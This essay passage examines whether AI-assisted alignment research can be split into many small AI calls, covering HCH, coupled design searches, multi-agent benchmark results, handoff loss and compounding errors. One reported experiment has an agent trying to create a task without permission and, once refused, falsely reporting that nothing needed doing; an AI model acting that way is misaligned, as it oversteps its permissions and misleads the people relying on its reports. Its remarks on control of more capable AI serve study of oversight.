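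In a ten-level tree, a message from the bottom has to get past nine people. An ordinary mistake that each person has a 10% chance of passing on reaches the top about once in a billion times, while a very persuasive one that each has a 90% chance of passing on gets there 39% of the time. A billion people will make many mistakes, and those that reach the top will tend to be the most persuasive. The tree that decided the formula avoided this problem because each copy could only answer yes or no, which left no room for an argument, but research results need much longer answers.

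Even an ideal HCH could give bad answers. Its definition requires only that the machine answer as the person would after consulting it, and more than one set of answers may satisfy this. A commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gives it, the definition is satisfied. Christiano accepted that HCH has no unique solution if the chains of questions can go on forever, and said that people would have to do work to rule out the bad solutions. In the EXP proof, each question concerns an earlier step than the one before, so the questions always end and only one set of answers is possible. People asking each other open-ended questions about research would need some similar rule.

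One commenter suggested to Wentworth that HCH is vulnerable mainly because the people in it seldom test their beliefs against the world. They proposed replacing each person with a laboratory of scientists, who could run experiments on a good share of the subquestions, so that claims would have to pass tests as well as persuade readers. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if experiments were available. He thought a group of his own copies might manage without them, because existing knowledge contains far more evidence than any new experiment could add. But the copies would have to spend a huge portion of their effort on staying grounded. He also noted that well-meaning people tend to avoid tests they expect their own answers to fail. Shah agreed that persuasive messages could become a major problem, but saw no good evidence from real organisations that they make teamwork pointless.

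How much experiments would help depends on the subtask. The designers of a tamper-proof chip monitor can hire engineers to break into it, and a programmer can run the code. But nobody can safely test whether an AI much more capable than people would stay under control once it had a real chance to escape. The tree would have to settle that question largely by argument, so a persuasive mistake would be most likely to go unnoticed on that question.

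## Whether a search for a design can be split into local problems

A tree of workers that can't try every possible answer has to divide the search, and how much that saves depends on which choices affect one another. Suppose a design involves twenty yes-or-no choices, which allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible designs. A team that knew nothing about them might have to try them all. But if the choices fall into four groups of five, and the groups don't affect one another, the team can find the best setting for each group separately. Each group has 32 settings, so the whole search takes 128 trials.

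*My decomposition of the alignment problem* explains this by saying that when subproblems are independent, their degrees of freedom add up instead of multiplying. It also warns that people can't choose which parts are independent, because that depends on the problem.

Splitting a design into independent parts doesn't help much if nobody can tell when one part is right. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only test whether the door opens would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 500. In a research project, a proved lemma or a component that passes its test works like a click. Research on controlling an AI much more capable than people may offer fewer such signs of partial success, since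 a half-right method could look much like a useless one or a finished one.

Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. Tempus's watch falls apart whenever he puts it down unfinished. Hora makes units of ten pieces that hold together, then joins them into larger units. If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding a piece, Tempus takes thousands of times as long as Hora. A project made of short AI calls is interrupted constantly, so it needs intermediate results that hold together like Hora's units.

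### Two teams that get stuck

Suppose two teams are designing the tamper-proof chip monitor. One chooses the case and the other chooses the alarm, and both want the complete monitor to get the highest possible score out of ten.

| | Wired alarm | Radio alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Metal case | 6 | 1 |
| Ceramic case | 3 | 9 |

The metal case is stronger than the ceramic one, but it blocks radio signals. A radio alarm is better than a wired one because a thief can cut a cable, and the hole for the cable also weakens the ceramic case.

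If the teams start with the metal case and the wired alarm, they score 6. Changing only the case lowers the score to 3, and changing only the alarm lowers it to 1. Each team therefore keeps what it has, so they never reach the design that scores 9. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a position that nobody can improve by acting alone. Kauffman and Johnsen (1991) studied when species that evolve together reach such positions, given that a change in one species affects which changes help the other.

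If the teams start with the metal case and the radio alarm, the result depends on who moves first. If the case team does, it switches to ceramic and the design reaches 9. If the alarm team does, it switches to a cable and the design settles at 6. If both move at once, they get a ceramic case and a cable, which scores 3. Then they both switch back, and they can repeat this cycle forever.

This partly answers Wei Dai's question about why shared aims and free labour would not be enough. Both teams want the same thing, and extra workers wouldn't help if each could still change only one part. Somebody has to consider changing both parts together, which takes only four trials here.

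Joint search takes many more trials as the number of choices grows. If two of the four groups of five choices affect each other, somebody has to search those ten choices together, which takes 1,024 trials instead of 64 and raises the total from 128 to 1,088. That is still about a thousandth of the full search, so a decomposition can still be useful with a few strong interactions. If every group affects every other, most of the reduction disappears.

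### What happens as the parts become more connected

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. He imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

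In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen. Teams on a project with this structure could work alone for a while, then exchange short summaries. As the walls get thinner, a single reading per room is less informative, and the teams have to exchange results more often.

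Simon accepted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in nature because systems made of stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. This is a good explanation of why existing systems divide so easily into parts. It is weaker evidence about undiscovered designs, since people and evolution probably found the easily divided ones first.

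*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the further problem that, in non-linear systems, a tiny difference in one part can have a large effect elsewhere. A summary that left out that difference would mislead the other teams. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Simon's idea to language models. It argues that developers should get reliability from how they organise the models instead of from training each one, because each model can attend to only a limited amount of text. This explains why limited agents need structure, but it doesn't establish that the parts of a particular task are linked weakly enough for the structure to work.

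In the late 1980s, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model, which lets researchers vary the coupling between choices in a design. A design consists of *N* choices. Each choice contributes an amount to the total score, and that amount depends on its own setting and the settings of *K* other choices. Researchers usually pick these amounts at random. One can picture the score as height in a landscape, where changing one choice is a single step.

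When *K* is 0, the landscape has one peak, and a team that improves each choice separately will always reach it. When *N* is 20 and *K* is 19, changing any choice alters all twenty contributions, so a design's score can't be used to predict its neighbours' scores. A design has a 1 in 21 chance of being a local peak, meaning that it scores higher than the 20 designs that differ from it in one choice. The landscape therefore has about 50,000 local peaks on average, and a team that changes one choice at a time will probably stop on one of the lower ones. The chip monitor is a small case with *N* = 2, *K* = 1 and two peaks.

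In the model, the peaks also sink towards the average score when a design is large and very strongly coupled, which researchers call the complexity catastrophe. Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999), in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, traced this to the model's mathematical assumptions and showed that relaxing any one of them reduces the effect. For planning a project, the prediction that more coupling creates more places to get stuck is more useful than the prediction of how bad those places are.

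*Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, by Marengo and Dosi, models organisations that learn by trial and error. In their model, a decentralised organisation is very unlikely ever to find the best solution when the parts of a problem depend heavily on one another. But a project to end the acute risk period only needs a solution that is good enough, and a monitor that scores 6 might be one.

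Dividing the work can help even with coupled problems. *Divide to Coordinate* (Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson, 1994) found that splitting a system into parts and improving each without regard for the others can produce a better whole than trying to improve the whole directly. The monitor shows how this could happen. Suppose the alarm team considers only its alarm and switches to radio while the case is still metal. The total drops from 6 to 1, but the case team then switches to ceramic and the total rises to 9. By ignoring the total, the alarm team got the project out of the trap. In a real project, someone would still have to measure the whole design and keep the best version, because a change that helps one part can just as easily make the whole worse.

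### What the remedies require

Engineers often deal with coupling by fixing an interface. Before the teams begin, somebody decides that the alarm will use radio and that the case must let radio signals through. Each team can then improve its own part without consulting the other. A rule that every alarm must use a cable would also have let them work separately, but it would have kept them at 6. Whoever sets the interface has to understand both parts well enough to choose the right rule before either part exists.

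Other couplings arise because the parts share a limited resource. The monitor has to cost less than $200 per chip, so the integrator might give $120 to the case team and $80 to the alarm team. Each team can then search separately within its share. In a good split, the last dollar given to each team improves the monitor by about the same amount, and the integrator can find that split only by learning what each team would do with more money. Letting the teams trade money would reveal some of this, as the shared house's price on infection risk did for its residents.

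If nobody knows enough at the start, the integrator can let the teams work for a while, combine their results and revise the plan. This needs a test of the whole design and someone who can work out which parts to change, since testing a design that scores 6 doesn't show whether another could score 9.

*Dealing with complexity* (2015) simulated an organisation that starts with a few elements of a system and adds the others in chunks. This often produced a better system than searching over all the elements from the start, especially when the organisation dealt with the most influential elements first and left the most dependent ones until later. That order requires knowing in advance which elements are influential. The advantage could also vanish under time pressure, which any project racing a less careful rival would face.

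Each of these remedies lets the workers know less by requiring the integrator to know more. An AI integrator therefore can't also be weak in the sense of knowing little about the project.

### When the answer lies in another part

The engineer who agreed with Wentworth's essay described the problem from his own work. His projects combined lasers, algorithms and FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture). He often sketched the algorithms, studied the specifications of the lasers and chips, and worked out what the users needed. He wasn't the best person for each of these jobs, or even very good at them. But sometimes the best way to solve a laser problem was to switch algorithms, and sometimes the easiest way to solve an FPGA problem was to realise that the users' requirements weren't quite what the team had thought.

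A specialist given the subtask "fix the laser" will search through possible lasers. If the best answer is a new algorithm, more skill with lasers won't help the specialist find it. A reviewer may not notice the better answer either, because one who compares an expensive new laser with its specification will correctly approve the laser.

The engineer accepted that ten people can design a better product than any one of them could, but said they have to keep explaining things to one another until their understanding overlaps heavily. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people replaced them and each spent a tenth of the time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar turning point with AI agents that build web applications. As the team grew to about eight agents, each agent used less text to do its share, but beyond that each used more. The amount of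 text measures effort, not the quality of the result, so this finding supports only part of the engineer's prediction.

AI removes one reason for these limits. A single model can cover lasers, chips and algorithms, and one call could process all the specifications together. A laboratory could use such calls to suggest changes anywhere in the design. That would probably catch many problems of this kind, but the laboratory would lose the protection of giving each call only a small piece.

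### One problem that nobody can divide

Cases like these support Wentworth's objection that one subproblem people can't divide is enough to ruin a plan for aligning AI by decomposition. If there are 1,000 subproblems and people have a 99.9% chance of dividing each one well, their chance of dividing all of them well is only 37%. If their chance on each subproblem is 99%, they will almost certainly fail.

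A commenter replied that groups clearly achieve things that individuals can't, often because different parts of a company work on different parts of the same thing. Separate teams design the modules that make up computers, cars and many other products. Wentworth accepted that some problems divide well, but pointed out that 100 people can do more in a month than one person can, even if they don't divide the thinking finely, because one of them might do a very large part of it.

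The commenter then wondered whether big companies were working on divisible problems by definition, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire more people. If so, their success is not much evidence about the problems they avoided.

The 37% figure assumes that every subproblem is essential and that people get only one attempt at dividing the project. If there are two independent routes to a solution, each with a 37% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 60%. Designers of modular products can also choose a slightly worse design because it is easier to build in pieces. Alignment researchers could do the same if they knew of a method that could be split into separate parts, but nobody has shown that such a method exists.

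### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence on which tasks suit a team. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents. In the third, they discussed the task as equals, and the fourth used both a coordinator and discussion. The teams and the single agent had the same tools and the same total computation budget.

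| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 63.1%, and in Minecraft planning, the worst kind scored 17.0%.

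Kim and colleagues examined records of the agents' work to find out why. For a question about a company, the coordinator could send one agent to read news about regulation, another to search official filings and a third to assess the effects on the company's operations. None of them needed the others' results. A single agent went through the sources in turn and covered less material.

A typical Minecraft task was to make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone. The single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the right place and made the wall. The coordinator split the same task into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and making the wall. But looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs were pointless, and the agents used their budget on messages instead of thinking.

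Kim and colleagues rated the financial tasks 0.41 and the Minecraft tasks 0.42 on a complexity scale from 0 to 1, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. They attributed it to how much each step depended on the ones before it. They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain. Their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance when they tested it on new combinations, although it identified the best arrangement 87% of the time.

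The Minecraft result is a clear warning against dividing a task just because it can be divided. It is weaker evidence about long projects, since its tasks needed only a few steps and the teams were small. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) tested a longer task, processing a ledger of transactions in order. A chain of agents that each handled five transactions did better than a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The single agent became less accurate as its working text grew, while each new agent in the chain started with a short note. So a task whose steps must be done in order can still divide well, provided that the note contains what the next agent needs.

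### Whether AI can find good ways to divide a task

In a project with a million subtasks, people couldn't design every division themselves, so AI would have to choose many of them. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six systems that design their own teams of agents with a simpler method, which has one model answer each question five times and takes the most common answer. The simpler method usually did better, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which teams improved the results of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

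Those benchmarks might have been hard to divide, so Jwalapuram and colleagues made 588 problems that a person could divide easily. Each problem gave a month of share prices and a list of several investors' trades, then asked which investor could reach a certain profit or loss first or last. The calculations for one investor don't depend on those for another. GPT-5 got 57.0% right with repeated answers, and the best automatic system added only six points. The researchers also designed a team of agents by hand. One agent worked out the structure of the question, others found the prices and did the sums for each investor, and ordinary code passed the work between them. With this team, GPT-5 got 96.5% right at about the same cost as with repeated answers.

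Many of the automatic systems had not really divided the task. One of them, AFlow, produced 14 final designs, seven of which ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. A good division also needed capable models. The hand-designed team didn't help the older GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in finding the numbers and calculating with them.

People have designed other successful divisions of work. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a perfect score on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of smartphone tasks, with a system that gives planning, coordination and action to separate agents. *ReSo* (2025) found that divisions written by people led to more accurate answers than those written by GPT-4o. But a small model trained on examples of good divisions also beat GPT-4o, so the skill of dividing problems seems at least partly learnable.

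More recent results support this. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) used rewards to train two small models to plan how to answer questions that need several searches. The models planned better, answered more accurately, and learned not to divide questions too finely. In *StructRL* (2026), a language model writes the subtasks that a robot uses to learn household jobs. The robot succeeded 49.1% of the time with subtasks from Claude Opus 4.8 and 45.7% with subtasks from a much smaller model, so a fairly weak planner did nearly as well.

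In these experiments, researchers could compare the results with known answers or run the task repeatedly to see what worked. An AI that divides up the problem of aligning a much more capable AI would have neither advantage. It might also have to notice, as the engineer did with his lasers, that it had put the boundaries in the wrong place and that the answer to one team's problem lay in another team's work. None of these experiments was designed to test whether an AI can notice this.

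## What is lost when work passes through narrow interfaces

Even if a project puts every boundary in the right place, its workers still have to pass their results to one another through interfaces, meaning messages or documents. A worker who shortens a result to fit an interface leaves out details, some of which the next worker may need. The handoff loss is the resulting increase in the chance of failure.

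### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Sometimes a worker can't put the missing part into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". He knew how to ride a bicycle and swim, but he couldn't explain how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge.

In other cases, a worker could easily write the missing part down but doesn't know that it matters. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, the sociologist describes physicists who tried to build a certain kind of laser from journal articles. The articles were good, but everyone who relied on them alone failed, because nobody had realised that the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Builders who had visited a working laboratory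 copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in writing. In one example, physicists at Moscow State University reported that their sapphire crystals kept vibrating far longer than any in the West. They hung the crystals from Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, but couldn't describe exactly how to do it. Western laboratories matched the result only after a group from Glasgow had visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team had visited Glasgow.

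Copies of one language model avoid much of this problem because they have had the same training, so each copy already has the others' skills. Anything new that a call acquires while it runs comes from material it has read or written, and a developer could pass all of that to the next call. The problem returns when a call may pass on only a short note. The note has to describe the work before it is clear which details will matter, a difficulty that the people who built the first working lasers also faced.

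### A relay of ten-minute programmers

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested how well people could solve problems through such notes. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require an insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code. A second player then took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the answer, which the website could check automatically.

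The 103 volunteer programmers began 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They worked for 48 hours in total and solved four problems. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 problems. But the average problem received 72 minutes of work, so many relays stopped at about the point where a lone programmer might have finished.

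Some relays went well. On a problem called Prize Strings, the players quickly built on one another's work and found the answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest relay, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never solved it. One line of code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. A player had to understand both the problem and a long program to find it, and ten minutes was too short for that.

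One participant sometimes received ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole turn reading. This participant made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task. In one problem, for instance, the program needed a fast test for prime numbers, which the participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Players also began to label their notes and cross out dead ends, and in at least one relay they proposed devoting some turns entirely to tidying up.

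Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and Owain Evans, who wrote it up with him, thought inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay than alone. But they had not compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. Goldhaber said later that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

Wentworth was much less charitable. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that players kept repeating one another's work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked in a company should have expected this. His account fits the complaints about reading time, but not the relays in which people did build on earlier work. The experiment does show that extra players help little when catching up takes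 as long as a turn, but it was too small and uncontrolled to show that people can't divide such problems.

### Why an ideal single agent has nothing to gain from a handoff

A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so for AI workers the content of the notes matters more than the time needed to read them. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Roughly, nobody can get more information about a question out of some data by processing the data. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has read and worked out, and *M* a note that the agent writes from *C*. Then

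I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I(*Y*; *C*) is the amount of information that *C* contains about *Y*.

The proof is that an agent with *C* could write the note itself, then do whatever the receiver would have done. The best possible use of *C* therefore produces no more errors than the best possible use of *M*. Passing on a note does no harm only if the note keeps everything relevant to the answer.

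Tran and Kiela conclude that a team cannot beat a single agent with the same budget of thinking tokens, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. They assume that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, the text it has in view, and that the receiver learns nothing from outside, such as the result of a new experiment.

They tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, using four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. With 1,000 thinking tokens per question, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average. The best of five kinds of team, in which two agents debated, reached 38.8%. A chain of agents that worked through planned steps and passed messages forward reached 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, three kinds of team came within a percentage point of the single agent's 42.6%, but the chain reached only 38.7%. Several kinds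 of team clearly beat the single agent only with 100 tokens, which is too few for either side to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela also examined how Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through the questions. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the chain was right on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the chain wrote down the correct answer but lost it before the end. On the 72 questions, the chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent did, and often found an answer that the single agent never reached. Dividing the work therefore widened the search but also made its findings easier to lose.

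These questions were short, so the single agent had little chance to lose track of a long text. To test a harder case, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain did clearly better at 70%. The chain also did better when they replaced 70% of the tokens with a mask symbol. The single agent kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the tokens, and it stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. The chain seems to help most when the text is misleading. But random tokens only crudely imitate a long project, where most of the text is the agent's own earlier work.

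### When a fresh start is worth the loss

Anchan and Sen, in whose ledger test a chain of agents did better than a single one, also modelled that situation. They compare the mistakes caused by a longer text with what is lost in the handoff at each fresh start.

In their example, agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a note to a new agent takes 300. Anchan and Sen measure unreliability by the negative logarithm of the chance of success, because these amounts can be added from one step to the next. For small values, this is almost the same as the chance of failure, so 0.02 means about 2%. They assume for illustration that a step with *c* tokens in view costs

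*g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*,

and that each handoff costs a further 0.02.

Suppose the agents hand over after every transaction. Each new agent reads 1,700 tokens, made up of the instructions, the note and one transaction. Its step costs 0.0105, or 0.0305 including the handoff. A single agent doing the whole ledger has 5,800 tokens to read at the twelfth transaction, and that step costs 0.031, slightly more than a new agent's step with the handoff. But the earlier handoffs cost more than they saved, so the chain of agents is cheaper overall only on ledgers of 22 transactions or more. If each handoff cost 0.05, the ledger would need at least 52 transactions.

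Handing over after every transaction is wasteful. In this model, the best number of transactions per agent on a long ledger is about √(2*h*/*a*), where *h* is the handoff loss and *a* is how much each extra transaction raises the cost of the next step. Here *h* is 0.02 and *a* is 0.002, which gives about 4.5. The same assumptions imply these chances of completing a ledger without a mistake:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent after each transaction | New agent after every five |
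|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If accuracy did not fall as the context filled, the chain would never outperform a single agent that reads the whole ledger, however long the ledger was. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion, and the model reproduces it as a special case. The number of agents also matters less than it seems. A single agent that cleared its context and continued from its own summary would count as a chain here, because it would face the same choice between working from a long text and working from a summary that omits some of it.

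Anchan and Sen then measured both effects with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The test ledgers were harder than the example. Some transactions released money held by an earlier transaction but gave only a reference number, so the agent had to look up to twelve transactions back to find the amount. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context and 71% wrong with more than 36,000.

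To measure the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen had an agent process twelve transactions, then ran the next five twice, once continuing the conversation and once starting fresh from a note. With notes averaging 183 tokens, agents that started fresh made mistakes on 2.0% of the steps that counted, compared with 5.2% for those that continued. After allowing for the shorter text, Anchan and Sen estimated the handoff loss at 0.036. It was 0.077 for notes of 137 tokens and 0.015 for notes of 255. These estimates are very rough. The 95% interval for the 0.036 estimate runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss might be zero or five times the estimate.

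From these measurements, Anchan and Sen calculated that a chain of agents handling five transactions each should overtake the single agent on ledgers of about 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. They tested their predictions on 100 ledgers at each of three longer lengths. This table shows the percentage of ledgers on which the agents made no mistake in any scored step or in passing on the balance.

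| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

No prediction was wrong by more than nine percentage points. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation after all the runs were complete, so these weren't forecasts in the usual sense, but the calculation used no results from the full chains. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the results support the model's account of long ledgers but don't locate the crossover. The chain was also too unreliable to use. On ledgers of 100 transactions, it reached the correct final balance only 10% of the time, although the single agent never did.

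The notes worked partly because Anchan and Sen knew what each note had to contain. They told each agent to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, and no transaction reversed another from more than twelve steps earlier. In a research project, nobody can set such a limit on how far back a later worker will need to look.

Long contexts can also make a model less likely to follow its instructions. Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant text. It got between 3.5% and 6% of the answers wrong, with no clear increase even after 63,000 tokens. But its instructions, which came before the irrelevant text, also told it to finish with a line in a particular format. The share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5%, though most of those responses still gave the correct number. This failure is worrying for projects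 that rely on written instructions to limit what their agents may do. A fresh call would probably help, though repeating the instructions near the end of the text might be enough.

### Why stronger models gain less

If a more capable model can cope with a long text, dividing the work should help it less. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe each note as an information bottleneck, a message that should be as short as possible while keeping what the receiver needs. They write the gain from a handoff as

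gain = H(*M* | *m*) − *β*Δ,

where *M* is now the sender's whole context and *m* is the note. H(*M* | *m*) is the amount of information in the context that the note leaves out, and Δ is the part of it that the next worker needed. The weight *β* is larger for stronger models.

Leaving text out helps a weak model because irrelevant text distracts it. A stronger model can pick out what it needs, so it gains little from the shorter text, but it can't use a fact the note omits. Yu and colleagues did not measure *β*, and they used the structure of each task to judge how hard it would be to write an adequate note. The formula therefore suggests when a handoff should help, but not by how much.

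In the main experiment, two groups of workers followed the same sequence of subtasks. Workers in one group could see everything that earlier workers had seen and done, while those in the other received only short notes. On the web research task, the subtasks were independent, so the second group needed no notes. The table shows how many points the score changed when notes replaced the full history. The models become more capable from left to right.

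| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Web research | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Trip planning, common-sense checks | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office tasks | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Trip planning, hard limits such as the budget | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

The strongest model gained the least on four of the six measures, but gains did not fall steadily as models got stronger. GPT-4o-mini often gained more than the weaker Qwen2.5-7B. The figures also overstate the teams' advantage, because following a fixed list of subtasks had often made the workers with the full history worse than an ordinary agent. In the same household tests, an ordinary agent that organised its own work did at least as well as the team with every model. With Qwen3.5-27B, it succeeded 99.3% of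 the time, compared with 93.3% for the team.

The effect can reverse with a different model, as one trip shows. The request was for three days in Tucson, starting from Oakland, on a budget of $1,400. The planning program gave a team of agents separate instructions for transport, accommodation, meals and sights, but gave none of them the budget. With GPT-4o-mini, the team still produced a plan within budget, while the workers with the full history left out the accommodation. With Qwen3.5-27B, the workers with the full history stayed within budget, but the team's plan cost $1,599.

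An office task failed in a different way. On Thursday 30 November 2023, a user asked for a new task due "next Friday", 8 December, if visits to a website had passed a certain level. In the Qwen3.5-27B team, the agent that read the records wrote down 1 December, and the agent that created the task copied it. The form they used had no space for the words "next Friday" or the current date, so the second agent couldn't see the mistake. With GPT-4o-mini, the first agent worked out the correct date but tried to create the task without permission. When the system refused, the agent reported that nothing needed to be done. With both models, agents that could see the full history created the task correctly.

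To check that missing facts were responsible, Yu and colleagues removed needed details from the notes. In the household tasks, leaving out objects' locations and states lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 5.2 points, but each weaker model's by only 1.5. In online shopping, however, notes that contained only product names lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 7.8 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by only 1.0. Missing facts clearly do harm, but the claim that they always harm stronger models more has less support.

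### What longer messages and shared files can repair

Yu and colleagues prove that a team with no limit on message length can do anything a single agent can, because each worker can pass on its entire context and the next can continue from the same point. Long enough messages can therefore prevent any loss in handoffs between copies of one model, but the team then has the same trouble with long texts as a single agent. In Anchan and Sen's model, a note is at its best length when the distraction from one more token would cancel out the benefit of the information it preserves.

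A shared file avoids some of this difficulty, because workers can open only the parts they need. If the second office agent could have read the original request and the date, and questioned the form, it might have caught the wrong Friday. With the $1,400 budget in a shared file, every travel agent would have known the limit, but the agent choosing a hotel still wouldn't have known how much the others were going to spend. Somebody would still have to divide the money or check the total, as with the $200 limit on the chip monitor.

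A note can also be good enough for the next worker but not for a later one. In the ledger, an agent processing a deposit needs only the current balance. If it passes on only the new balance, an agent releasing a hold several transactions later won't know how much was held. According to Yu and colleagues, a note that suffices for the next worker is sure to suffice for later workers only if the next worker's result already reflects everything the later ones will need from the original context. A complete record of the work would solve the ledger problem, because the transaction includes a reference number that the agent can look up. The physicists who built lasers from articles had no such clue that they should ask about the wire.

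AI developers have one advantage over those physicists because they can save the context of a finished call and ask it new questions later, much as a person in strong HCH can return to an earlier conversation. This could replace some of the personal contact that Collins found so important, but only if someone thinks of the right questions to ask.

Better sharing does not correct mistakes either. Every player in the 41-person relay could see the faulty line. In the ledger experiment, when agents started from a wrong balance, they got 283 of 340 later percentage fees wrong, partly because they applied the percentage to the wrong amount. A project with many handoffs in a row also needs each one to lose almost nothing. At a loss of 0.015 per handoff, the lowest that Anchan and Sen measured, a chain of 100 handoffs would avoid any loss only 22% of the time. A chain of a million would need a loss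 of about one in a million per handoff. Schemes that vote on tiny steps therefore pass on the complete state of the task instead of a summary, which is possible only when that state is small.

Wider interfaces also weaken some of the protection expected from dividing the work. Passing on an entire context makes it even easier for a plan to outlast the time limit on a single call. Reviewers also have more to read. They could read a 255-token note in about a minute, but the single agent had about 40,000 tokens (roughly 30,000 words) in view by the end of a 100-transaction ledger. Reading that would take about two hours, four times the half hour allowed for each document in the million-subtask example.

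## Whether errors can be contained across a million small steps

A message can include everything the next worker needs and still contain a mistake. Suppose a chain of *s* steps succeeds only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chain succeeds with probability *p*^*s*. As with the 1,000 subproblems that people had to divide well, 99.9% reliability gives a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. For a million steps, the chance is less than one in 10^434. To have a 90% chance of finishing a million steps, a model would have to make no more than about one mistake per ten million steps.

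*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that language models became far less accurate on long versions of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, even with an explicit algorithm to follow. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

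### Voting on one step at a time

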